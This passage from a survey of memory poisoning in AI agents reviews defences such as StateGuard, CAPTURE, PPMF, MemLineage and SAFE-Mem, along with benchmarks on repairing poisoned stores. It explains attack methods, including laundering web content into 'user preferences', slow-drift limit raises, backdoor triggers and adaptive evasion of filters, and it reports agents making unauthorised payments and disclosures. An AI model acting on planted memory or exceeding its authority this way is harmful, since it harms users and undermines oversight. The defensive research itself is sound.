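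One version of the auditor looks for any future harm, while a targeted version looks for the three kinds of change that the harm score measures, such as a weaker need for permission. Either version can run on one model or take a majority vote of three. Xu and colleagues tested them on their ULSPB benchmark. The table shows results for the targeted auditor with three models. The last two columns give the percentages of harmless changes it reversed and harmful changes it missed.

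| Agent's model | Harm score without StateGuard | Harm score with it | Harmless changes reversed | Harmful changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.42 | 0.06 | 59 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.53 | 0.05 | 59 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.42 | 0.14 | 49 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.35 | 0.03 | 61 | 4 |

The auditing costs less than $0.004 per conversation on average in every version. A perplexity filter, by comparison, missed 90–96% of the harmful changes, because sentences such as a rule to stop asking for confirmation are ordinary English.

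StateGuard's main drawback is that it also reverses harmless changes, between 48% and 61% of them across all versions. An agent that saved nothing would have a harm score of zero, so a score near zero is less impressive when the auditor also discards about half of what the agent should have learned. The targeted auditor's criteria also match those of the harm score, which makes a low score easier to achieve. Still, the targeted auditor does distinguish between harmful and harmless changes, since it removed about 95% of the harmful ones and only 49–61% of the harmless ones.

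Xu and colleagues call the high false-positive rate acceptable for a safety-first defence and suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of discarding them. If an agent made ten harmless changes in a day, the user would face five or six unnecessary questions. Users asked this often may start approving everything, and a habit of skipping confirmation is one of the risks the benchmark was built to study. The question also has to show the exact text of the entry, because the conditional attacks described earlier work by getting a user to say yes to something that sounds unrelated.

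### Telling a change of mind from an attack

A strict reviewer is most likely to be wrong when a user's preferences really change. Suppose an agent has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations, and six weeks later it reads that she now wants short summaries without code. She may have become a manager, she may want brevity only in certain meetings, or she may have been sarcastic after a long answer. The sentence may also come from an attacker's document. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *CAPTURE*.

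They first prove a limit on simple rules. Many systems decide whether to accept a change by looking at where it came from and how long ago something last confirmed the old preference. For any rule that uses only these two facts:

share of planted changes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

The quantity δ measures how much planted changes differ from genuine ones, in the features the rule can detect, when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It runs from 0, when the rule cannot tell them apart, to 1, when they never overlap. The share of genuine changes that the rule accepts can exceed the share of planted ones it accepts by at most δ, because δ limits the difference in how often any detectable pattern occurs in the two groups. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects 10% of genuine changes must accept at least 60% of planted ones.

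CAPTURE is designed to do better by using the interaction history. One model extracts a claim from each message or document and notes whether it sounds general or limited, and permanent or temporary. A second component then keeps the old belief, adds a new one, restricts the old belief to certain situations, revises it, quarantines the claim or asks the user.

The system stores a quarantined claim but can't retrieve it, and drops the claim if nothing supports it within about 14 days. This allows time for a genuine change to appear in the user's behaviour, but it also delays the system's response to that change.

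The mathematical limit does not apply to asking the user, because the answer adds new information. Asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question, measured in equivalent percentage points of error, plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the error rate of the best rule that decides without asking. If that rule is wrong 20% of the time and users answer wrongly 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile as long as the burden is equivalent to less than 15 percentage points of error. Hossain and colleagues set the system to ask at most once in 12 interactions.

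They tested it on 480 simulated conversations, including 132 genuine changes and 192 poisoning attempts. The table gives percentages. "Poisoning succeeds" means the attack affected a response, and the last column covers sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints that the system should have ignored.

| Method | Poisoning succeeds | Genuine changes followed | False updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6 | 85.7 | 41.2 |
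| Filter by source only | 20.0 | 74.1 | 19.6 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 | 8.9 |

CAPTURE follows nearly as many genuine changes as a system that favours recent statements, but less than a quarter as much poisoning succeeds. Part of this gain comes from its training data. Hossain and colleagues trained a simpler system on the same labels and, from the comparison, attribute 4.4 percentage points of the reduction in poisoning to CAPTURE's design. The test conversations came from the same generator as the training conversations, but with different users, topics and attack wordings.

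In 50.7% of the successful attacks, a user pasted a passage from the attacker's document into the chat. The system then recorded the user as the source, because a channel label can't identify who wrote the text.

An adaptive attacker who had CAPTURE's published weights raised the attack success rate from 11.5% to 24.7%. Against this attacker, the plain source filter was slightly more secure, though it followed fewer genuine changes. CAPTURE also adds about 630 milliseconds to each turn, so its advantage over the simpler filter depends on how much a service's operators value following genuine changes and on whether attackers can study the defence.

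## Can provenance checks limit what stored poison can do?

Provenance checks limit what the poison that gets past the filters can do. The system stores each entry with a record of where it came from. Before an agent acts on the entry, the system checks whether that kind of source can justify that kind of action. For example, a web page may be good enough for answering a question about train times, but not for deciding where to send the user's money.

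Provenance checks need a record of each entry's source that survives rewriting, and often it doesn't. Suppose an agent reads a web page that recommends a workflow for setting up monitors. When the agent condenses the session into memory, it may record the workflow as the user's own, with nothing pointing back to the page. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built StateGuard, call this memory provenance laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. The rewritten entry contains no command for an injection filter to find, and it carries the authority of something the user said.

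### How often models launder

Xu and colleagues measured laundering in memories that six small open models wrote from the same material. The main cases came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the memory presents outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation. Attack success is the share in which the agent later carried out the unauthorised action. The table gives both as percentages of 96 malicious cases, with no defence in place.

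| Model that wrote the memory | Laundering rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 | 5.2 |

Nearly every memory obscured its source, although most caused no harm in the one task that followed. Xu and colleagues argue that these memories are still unsafe because they keep their false authority. The largest model obscured sources no more than the others did but caused far more unauthorised actions, perhaps because its summaries kept more of the details needed to carry out an action.

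These are old, small models, and they were instructed to write helpful memories, with no tracking of sources. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They built 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the user states a claim directly in one history, while in the other the same claim comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion.

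On average, the models gave 17.8% of the unauthorised claims more authority than their source allowed, from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference from the older models' rates probably arises because the newer models saved only 26.0% of these claims in any form. About two-thirds of those they saved (17.8 / 26.0 ≈ 68%) gained authority. The newer models also saved only 61.5% of the legitimate claims that the user had stated directly.

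Better instructions reduce laundering but don't eliminate it. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. This fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record who made the claim, how certain the source was and whether the user had endorsed it. That is a large improvement for one change to a prompt, but it still relies on the model that does the laundering to prevent it.

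### A label the model cannot rewrite

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), proposed by Xu and colleagues, keeps the source label outside the text that the model writes. The platform (the software that runs the agent) assigns the label based on the channel through which the content arrived. If a memory contains a claim that the user has confirmed something, PPMF ignores the claim and looks for a confirmation event in the platform's own records.

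The labels form an order of trust, from lowest to highest:

unknown < outside content < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

When the model combines several sources, PPMF applies a rule to each claim *q* in the new memory:

authority(q) ≤ minimum of authority(o), over all sources o that support q

A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source unless a recorded event, such as the user's confirmation, raises it. That event must apply to the same user, target, type of action and scope. Likewise, if a trusted tool has read a web page, its output is trusted only as much as the page.

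Before the agent uses a tool, a gate compares the authority of the relevant claims with the risk of the action.

| Risk class | Examples | Minimum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search, retrieve, inspect a page | Outside content |
| Navigation | Open a saved workflow or account page | User history |
| Outside effect | Post, send an email, delete a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Pay, book, check out | User-confirmed |
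| Credentials | Change a password | User-confirmed |

Suppose a user has confirmed that she pays her rent to Oakfield Lettings. The agent later reads an account number for Oakfield on a web page and stores the name and number in a single memory. Her confirmation covers the payee but not the account number, which has only the authority of outside content.

At the end of the month she asks the agent to pay the rent. The payment needs a payee and an account number, and the gate uses the lower of their two authority levels. Here the lower level is outside content, which is too low for a purchase, so the gate refuses or asks her to confirm the account number. If she confirms it, the platform records a confirmation for that account and the payment can go ahead. If she only wants to know which number the page gave, the agent can tell her without confirmation, because reading requires only the outside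 content level.

A cruder system might give the whole memory the label of its most trusted source, and the payment would go through. Using the label of the least trusted source would stop the payment but also discard her confirmation of the payee. PPMF avoids both errors by tracing each detail separately. When it can't determine which of several memories supplied a detail, it gives that detail the label of the least trusted one.

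### With and without the gate

The table shows attack success as a percentage. The content filter blocks memories that contain things such as web addresses or payment terms.

| Test | No defence | Content filter | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 93.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Attacks with more indirect wording | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 |
| AgentDojo cases | 49.0 | 28.1 | 0 |
| Cases built from AgentDojo run records | 100.0 | 51.8 | 0 |
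| Web sandbox, where success required a real change on a server | 100.0 | 30.0 | 0 |

PPMF also allowed all the harmless actions in these tests, whereas the content filter blocked half of them in the synthetic set and all of them in the sandbox.

The perfect score follows largely from how the tests were designed. Every harmless high-risk action had a confirmation record, none of the malicious ones did, and the gate checks for exactly that record, so the rule was bound to separate them if the labels were honest. The tests do show that paraphrase doesn't defeat the rule, which is an advantage over text filters, but they provide little evidence of how often a legitimate action in daily use would have the right record.

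On AgentDojo, the agent completed only 4.2% of the harmless tasks without a defence, compared with 100% under PPMF. This is odd because a gate can only block actions. The improvement must come from something else, most likely the different memories that the PPMF version wrote.

Xu and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Writing the source into the memory's text, without the gate, left attack success at 96.7% and 100% in two synthetic tests and raised it from 8.3% to 21.9% in one AgentDojo test. The gate alone, applied to ordinary memories without reliable labels, stopped every attack but also blocked every harmless action in the synthetic tests, because it found no confirmation for any of them. Searching for signs of the source after laundering had no effect because the signs were gone.

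One combination without the gate, a filter that read the preserved labels, stopped every attack and blocked nothing harmless in four tests. The experiments therefore support preserving labels more strongly than they support this particular gate. The gate should still be more useful than a filter in practice, because it leaves outside content available for low-risk tasks.

In an independent test, Zhan and colleagues found that recent models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases when given laundered memories without labels. They then tested a full pipeline in which a model guessed which message supported each memory, and the system labelled the memory by that message's source. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. Because guessed labels can be wrong, the design of the test explains less of this result than it does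 of PPMF's. But the method picks one main message for each memory, which could be a problem for entries like the rent memory, where two sources each supply part of the content.

### Who wrote it and what it came from

PPMF is built on the assumption that nobody can alter its labels and that the platform knows which sources a claim came from. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses both problems. In its system, MemLineage, each writer (the user, the agent or a tool) signs its entries with its own secret key. The signature covers both the label and the text, so changing either invalidates it. The system also records every entry in a log that allows additions but no undetected deletions.

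Signatures alone don't stop laundering, because a signature only shows who wrote an entry. When an agent summarises an attacker's page, it signs the summary with its own key, and the signature is genuine. In scripted tests of three types of attack, signatures alone stopped only the type in which the planted entries came from an unregistered writer.

MemLineage therefore also keeps a derivation graph. When the agent writes a new entry, the graph links it to the entries that were in the model's context at the time, called its parents. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry's label then follows from its parents' labels:

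trust(c) = maximum over parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

Trust numbers run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so higher numbers mean less trust. The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore takes the least trusted label among the parents whose influence on it exceeds τ. An untrusted label passes down a chain of any length as long as every link has a weight above τ.

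If no link is strong enough, the formula gives 0, which means trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the gate. Losing track of a source therefore makes an entry fully trusted in MemLineage's default setting, whereas PPMF would make it less trusted.

The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. This covers every recorded parent, but it also marks a summary as untrusted merely because an outside document was in the context. A more selective method uses a second language model to score each parent's influence.

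### Choosing the threshold

To show how the threshold can fail, Ouyang and Hou scripted a judge that grows less confident at each step of a chain. The weight of the link at step K is:

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

At the fifth step, the link strength is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216. The last link is always the weakest, so it determines whether the untrusted label reaches the end of the chain. The thresholds tested were 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and higher.

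| Steps in the chain | Weight of the last link | Highest tested threshold at which the label survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

According to the paper's introduction, a test with one step would suggest a threshold of up to 0.30, while five steps require 0.10 or less. The first number doesn't match the results, where 0.30 is the limit for three steps. With one step, the label still survives at 0.50, and by the formula it would survive at anything below 0.9. The figure for five steps is correct for the thresholds tested, although any value below 0.216 would work. The correct numbers strengthen the paper's warning about one-step tests, because a developer who tested only single summaries might think 0.50 was safe and then lose the label at the third summary.

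However, the decay is assumed and was not measured in a real judge. Each weight compares an entry with its immediate parent, so it isn't obvious why the fifth summary should depend less on the fourth than the second did on the first. A real judge might score every link at 0.8 or give a random link 0.1, and a single low score is enough to lose the label.

### Six attacks out of six

MemLineage's gate checks the labels of the memories that supply each detail of a sensitive action. Ouyang and Hou tested it on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model. They made the agent vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in a tool's output as trusted instructions. All six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage.

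Under the agent's normal settings, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence, and again none succeeded with one. The drop from six to zero therefore shows what the gate can do when the model itself does not resist. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, and the test supplied the labels for trusted bills. The test is a good one for the gate, but it barely tests whether the graph can follow poison through a series of summaries.

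A smaller experiment comes closer to that, because the agent summarised an outside document into memory in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

Blocking an attack doesn't by itself complete the user's task. In the vulnerable setup, the user got a correct result in two of the six cases when the system only refused the payment, and in four when it could replace the attacker's values with trusted ones.

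An attacker who knows the design can target the recorded links between entries and their parents. Ouyang and Hou show that the default settings fail if the agent saves an entry without recording its parent, if the outside parent's weight falls to 0.20 when the threshold is 0.30, or if a chain with fading weights reaches five steps. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks. However, one of them blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, so it also blocked a genuine instruction that the user had saved directly.

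### Tracking within a run and after it

Fides, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks influence by following labels while an agent carries out a task. If a tool's result would make the whole conversation untrusted, Fides puts it in a variable, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading it. According to Ouyang and Hou, the labels disappear when the run ends, so a memory saved during the run would have no label later. They suggest using Fides on top of MemLineage.

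NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), examines the record of an agent's behaviour and traces how content from a source reached an action, even when the content influenced a decision without being copied. This should help with paraphrased content, which methods that look for matching words would miss. Because NeuroTaint runs offline, after the agent has acted, it cannot stop an action such as a payment.

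Even perfect tracing of influence does not show whether the influence was justified. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. They also found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to outcome, and they note that neither Fides nor NeuroTaint had been peer reviewed.

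### What distrust costs

Limiting the influence of untrusted sources also limits the good they can do. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured this with a memory that stores probabilities instead of sentences. For example, it might hold an 87% belief that a person works for one company and an 8% belief that she works for another. Each new report shifts the probabilities according to its reliability *r*:

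r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can't raise a report's reliability score above the limit set by its source. This matters because confident wording is easy to fake. A scoring model that judged reliability by wording gave confidently phrased poison an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged statements.

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the capped memory. It always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest statement. With ten or more false reports, it also always succeeded against a memory that followed the majority.

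The update rule explains why repetition didn't help the attacker. If there are only two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of its claim by r / (1 − r), where r is the channel's trust. With r = 0.2 this is 0.25, so each false report makes the falsehood less believable. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 repetition helps the attacker. This matches Singh's finding that the protection holds for trust up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

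An attacker can undo this protection by laundering the poison through a trusted tool. When the memory gave the same poison the tool's score, attack success returned to 100%. It fell to 0% again only when the content kept the low score of its original source. Singh simulated this step but did not do the hard part, which is building a system that can track the original source.

The cap also rejects true information from low-scored sources. With true corrections from a source scored at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the tests with the most conflicting information. By the same arithmetic, each true correction multiplied the odds in its own favour by about 0.43, so it counted as evidence against itself. A rule that ignored low-scored sources instead might lose less accuracy, but it would still miss corrections that came only from those sources.

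Singh assigned the trust scores by hand, and the tests used simulated reports and a small coding assistant with one code repository, so the loss in a real product could be much smaller or larger than 46 points. It will depend mainly on how many of a user's true updates arrive in emails, web pages and tool results. Most people probably receive many of their updates this way.

### When the labels mislead

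Xu and colleagues damaged PPMF's records to see how it would fail. The table gives percentages for the cases built from AgentDojo run records.

| Damage to the records | Attack success | Harmless confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 10% of source labels missing | 0 | 88.7 |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0 | 81.4 |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8 | 100 |
| 10% of risk classes lowered | 11.2 | 100 |

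Missing labels cause inconvenience, but attacks get through at about the rate at which labels are false. This test forged confirmations at random, whereas a real attacker who could forge one would choose the one the attack needed, so the 8.8% is a poor guide to the danger of a real break-in.

A label can also be correct and still mislead about who wrote the text. Anything a user pastes into a chat is labelled as the user's own, and so is the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Zhan and colleagues' policy would treat such a message as fully authorised, though PPMF would at least require confirmation before a payment.

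Risk classes are hard to get right too. PPMF assigns them in advance from a tool's name and declared effects, but an action's danger may depend on its details. A platform that classed loading an image as reading would have allowed the 2024 ChatGPT leak, which sent conversations out in an image's URL. Xu and colleagues also say that their tests don't fully cover harm that builds up from several low-risk steps.

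The last safeguard is the user, who has to notice when a confirmation request is wrong. PPMF ties each confirmation to a specific target, so saying yes to an unrelated question, as in the Gemini demonstration, wouldn't accidentally approve a payment. But the user may still approve an account number without checking it, especially if such requests are common. When Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting memories and let the agent retrieve ten, the gate refused 20.6% of actions the user had already confirmed, because the search had missed the confirmed memory. They did not test how people respond to repeated requests.

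### When the harm is an answer

All these gates check actions, such as sending, buying or deleting. If a poisoned memory says that a certain hotel is the best in town, an agent can recommend it without taking any such action. PPMF classifies the recommendation as reading, which outside content is allowed to support, so its gate lets the poison through by design. The same applies to most of the behaviour goals in the sleeper study, such as changing a meal plan because of a false medical condition.

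*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with four language models and attacks from MPBench. An attack counted as successful if the answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory, but not if it only reported what a document had said. Recall is the share of cases in which the system correctly remembered something the user had explicitly asked it to keep. The table gives the range across the four models, in percentages.

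| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8 | 71.5–79.5 |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4 | 67.9–81.1 |
| TMA-NM, a stricter provenance defence | 0.5–2.7 | 2.0–9.6 |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2 | 83.1–86.3 |

MemLineage barely reduced attack success. On GPT-5.6-terra, for example, the rate fell only from 26.7% to 24.6%. MemLineage was built to stop actions, though, so this result doesn't mean it failed at its own goal. TMA-NM stopped nearly all the attacks but lost most of what the user had asked the system to remember.

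SAFE-Mem extends the idea of a gate to answers by setting a minimum level for the claims that can be used to answer each question. It gives each claim one of five levels, in rising order of how strongly the claim binds the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A sentence from a web page cannot rise above description unless the user asks the system to keep it. If a page says the user's company has approved a product, the agent can use the claim to answer "What did the page say?" but not "Which product did we approve?" The system removes claims below the required level before it searches, so they never reach the model.

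The results are impressive, but SAFE-Mem's own developers produced them and also ran the competing defences. SAFE-Mem retrieves up to four passages of original text in addition to four claims, while the other systems retrieve only four facts. This probably explains why its recall is higher than with no defence at all, which a filter alone couldn't achieve. In harmless cases where a document merely suggested something about the user, SAFE-Mem avoided asserting the suggestion only about half the time, compared with 35–46% for the undefended system.

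Provenance checks also offer less protection when the lie is about the world instead of the user. The claim that a hotel is quiet and well run is a description, which a web page is allowed to supply and a traveller asking about hotels needs. Li and colleagues define an attack as a memory that gains authority its source never had, so a false review with the correct label falls outside their definition. The label may help the traveller if the answer mentions that the praise came from a single web page, but it doesn't show whether the praise is accurate.

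## How can a poisoned store be found and repaired?

A false hotel review with an accurate label can sit in a store for months before anybody doubts it. Once somebody notices a bad answer or a strange payment, the operator has to trace it to the entry that caused it and then find everything else the system made from that entry.

### Attacks that look normal at every step

An assistant professor at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary used 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory to study how memory poisoning unfolds over time. The assistant professor described the work in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), says the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access and notes that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are.

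The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The article gives no separate success rates for them, but reports that backdoor triggers and slow drift could get past checks applied to one step at a time.

A backdoor trigger leaves nothing to detect in the early steps. For example, an agent whose memory falsely says that one person's requests already have approval will behave normally until that person asks for something. With slow drift, every step changes a little, but no single change looks alarming. If an agent may pay bills of up to £50 without asking, and an attacker raises that limit by 10% at a time, a check that flags any rise above 20% will never fire, yet after 12 changes the limit will be about £157. Comparing the current limit with the original one would expose the attack.

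The researchers also found that risk did not always rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack developed, so a security team that closed its investigation when the agent seemed to recover would have stopped too early.

They therefore recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. Yang and colleagues' benchmark does this with 93 single-domain task sequences of 3 to 35 sessions each, and 31 sequences that mix four domains and last 5 to 60 sessions. In a harder version, the agent first works through a long history of ordinary chats, so its memory is already full when it encounters the poison.

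### Tracing harm to an entry

Unlike a tester, the operator of a live system doesn't know which entries were planted and has to work backwards from the harm. The most suspicious entry may not be the cause. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight with several memories in its context. One memory looks suspicious but does nothing, while an ordinary-looking one supplies the attacker's payment address. The harmful action disappears only when somebody neutralises the ordinary-looking memory and reruns the booking.

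This method tests cause and effect directly, but it needs one replay for each memory the agent retrieved. It can also miss duplicates. If two memories both contain the attacker's address, removing only one of them doesn't change the result, and testing every pair among ten memories takes another 45 replays.

The order in which an agent uses its tools is a clue that takes less work to check. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that make an agent email data to an outsider. The attacker's routing information was in memory, so the agent had to call its recall tool before its email tool, a sequence that was rare in sessions without a leak. This clue is available only if recall is a visible tool call. HERMES loads its memory file automatically, so its logs would contain no such call.

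### A small derivation graph

Suppose the operator has found the bad entry, and it is the one from the conference form, where an attacker added a line saying that the user always books through a certain travel site. The assistant has had a month to use it. The poison has travelled along this path:

attacker's line → booking entry → travel summary → embedding, cached answer and booking procedure

The table adds the harmless artefacts around that path and says what to do with each.

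| Artefact | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: always books through the travel site | The attacker's line in the form | Delete |
| Entry: is vegetarian | The user's own answer on the form | Keep, after checking with her |
| Entry: flies from Leeds | Her own message | Keep |
| Summary of her travel habits | All three entries | Rebuild from the two good entries |
| Embedding of the summary | The summary | Recompute from the new summary |
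| Cached answer about booking a trip to Lisbon | The summary | Delete |
| Procedure for booking trips | The summary and one completed booking | Rebuild without the attacker's site |
| List of vegetarian restaurants in Lisbon | The vegetarian entry | Keep |

Deleting the form would change nothing, because no later step reads it, but deleting only the booking entry would leave four poisoned artefacts. The assistant might then read the old summary in its next session and save the false preference again, so the safest approach is to stop it from writing to memory until the repair is complete. The new summary also has to exist before its embedding is computed, or the embedding would still describe the old one.

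Everything along the arrows is suspect, but some of it is still useful. The summary also records that she flies from Leeds, so rebuilding it preserves information that deleting it would lose. Rebuilding works only if the good inputs still exist. If the system discarded the original entries after summarising them, somebody has to separate the true parts of the summary from the false part by hand.

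### How MemSecBench tests a repair

*MemSecBench* also tests whether an agent can clean its own memory. For each case, Chen and colleagues define the malicious content once and follow it through three stages, called Write, Execute and Forget.

In one case, a handoff note in the agent's workspace says that once the volunteer list for a public event is settled, the agent may give adults' names and roles to a partner organisation without asking each person again. In the Write stage, the user asks the agent to read the handoff material and save useful guidance. In the Execute stage, the agent prepares for the event with a current document that requires fresh confirmation for such disclosures. The attack counts as harmful only if a record on a test server shows that the agent disclosed the names without that confirmation, so a plan or an unsent draft doesn't count.

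The Forget stage starts from a separate copy of the same poisoned store. The agent receives a general request to run a security check, compare its memories with the authoritative files in the workspace, and delete or correct only the memories it confirms are unsafe. The request doesn't identify the poison. The agent must also keep its legitimate memories, including some on the same subject as the poison, such as the rule to ask people before sharing their details.

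Chen and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES with three language models and four memory systems:

- The agent's **built-in memory** consists of text files. OpenClaw adds a search index, while HERMES keeps two small files.
- **Mem0** stores text with embeddings in a database.
- **Mem0-Graph** also links entries that mention the same names or topics.
- **A-MEM** stores notes with keywords and links, and a model can revise the links and labels as new notes arrive.

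The biggest drop between attack stages came when the agent had to act on what it remembered. It recalled the malicious content in 76.1% of all cases but followed it in 53.7%.

### Removing the poison is easier than keeping the rest

On average, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but preserved every required memory in only 62.5%. Repair succeeded, meaning the agent did both, in 56.1%. Of the remaining cases, about 30% of the total lost at least one required memory but had the malicious content dealt with, 6% kept every required memory along with the malicious content, and 7% failed on both counts.

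The preservation test is strict, because losing a single required memory counts as failure. The 62.5% therefore measures how often at least one required memory was lost, not how many were lost. The figure still supports Chen and colleagues' point that a benchmark reporting only removal will overstate how good a repair is.

The averages also hide very large differences. The table gives the percentage of poisoned stores that each combination repaired successfully.

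| Memory system | OpenClaw: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw: MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw: GPT-5.5 | HERMES: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HERMES: MiniMax-M3 | HERMES: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 46.3 | 70.2 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 35.1 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| A-MEM | 87.6 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 21.2 | 48.9 | 24.0 |

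With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of stores and HERMES repaired 24.0%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. They compared complete installations, each with its own connecting software and limits, so any of several parts could have caused it. A gap this large is a good reason not to call A-MEM, or any of these memory systems, easy to repair in general.

Resistance to attack also does not predict ease of repair. Switching OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro from built-in memory to A-MEM lowered the attack's success rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the rate of successful repair from 46.3% to 87.6%. With GPT-5.5, switching from built-in memory to Mem0-Graph cut the attack's success rate from 57.1% to 41.0% but barely changed the repair rate.

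These repair rates are probably optimistic for a store whose owner discovers the poison late. In the benchmark, repair begins straight after the Write stage, before any later task can copy the false rule into other artefacts. The agent also has authoritative files to check against, while a person with a false preference in her profile may have none. The judging covers only what each memory system exposes in a snapshot, so a hidden cache could still hold the poison after a repair judged successful.

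The verdicts are fairly reliable. The judging model agreed with one human annotator on 90.6% of 500 sampled records and with another on 91.8%. But each combination ran each case only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Four ways to clean a store

In MemSecBench, the agent decides what to delete. An operator can instead use a fixed method, and which one depends largely on what the system has recorded.

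Suppose an assistant has saved ten entries a day for 100 days. The first entry on day 61 was poisoned, and 12 later entries derive from it. Eight of those also contain useful information, while the other four only repeat the falsehood. A helper agent that browses the web wrote the poisoned entry and 249 good ones, and the main agent wrote the 12 derived entries. The table shows what each method would do on day 100.

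| Method | Entries removed | Entries with useful content lost | Poisoned entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the store | 1,000 | 995 | 0 |
| Roll back to the end of day 60 | 400 | 395 | 0 |
| Delete everything the helper wrote | 250 | 249 | 12 |
| Delete by lineage, with complete records | 13 | 8, or fewer if the system rebuilds them | 0 |

**Wiping** the store requires no knowledge of the attack. In MemSecBench, it passes the removal test and necessarily fails the preservation test. It also leaves other stores untouched, such as likes saved on a social media platform. If the attacker's document is still in the user's files, the assistant can read it again the next day.

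**Rollback** depends on having a snapshot from before the poisoning. StateGuard restores earlier text after each interaction, when a rollback loses very little. A sleeper entry may not cause visible harm for months, and a service that keeps snapshots for 14 days would have no clean one left. MemSecBench offers some evidence that restoring a store is technically practical. Chen and colleagues restored every memory system to give the Execute and Forget stages identical starting points. For OpenClaw's built-in memory, they restored the text files and rebuilt the search index from them. For Mem0-Graph, they checked that no link pointed to a missing entry. However, they did not measure rollback as a repair.

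**Deleting by source** requires a record of who wrote each entry. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a multi-agent memory system that records which agent created each entry, the protocol that agent used, its trust score at the time, and a dated history of every change and the agent that made it. An operator can use these records to isolate everything a compromised agent wrote.

The trust score can also help identify that agent. Contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower the score, and the system blocks the agent from writing or deleting once the score falls below 0.3. In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, an agent in one scenario behaved normally for 100 operations and then started injecting content that contradicted the store. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. A plausible false fact on a new subject might not lower the score at all, because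 it would contradict nothing in the store. The score stored with each entry is also the one the agent had at the time of writing, so its earliest poisoned entries would look trustworthy. An operator should therefore search by author, regardless of score.

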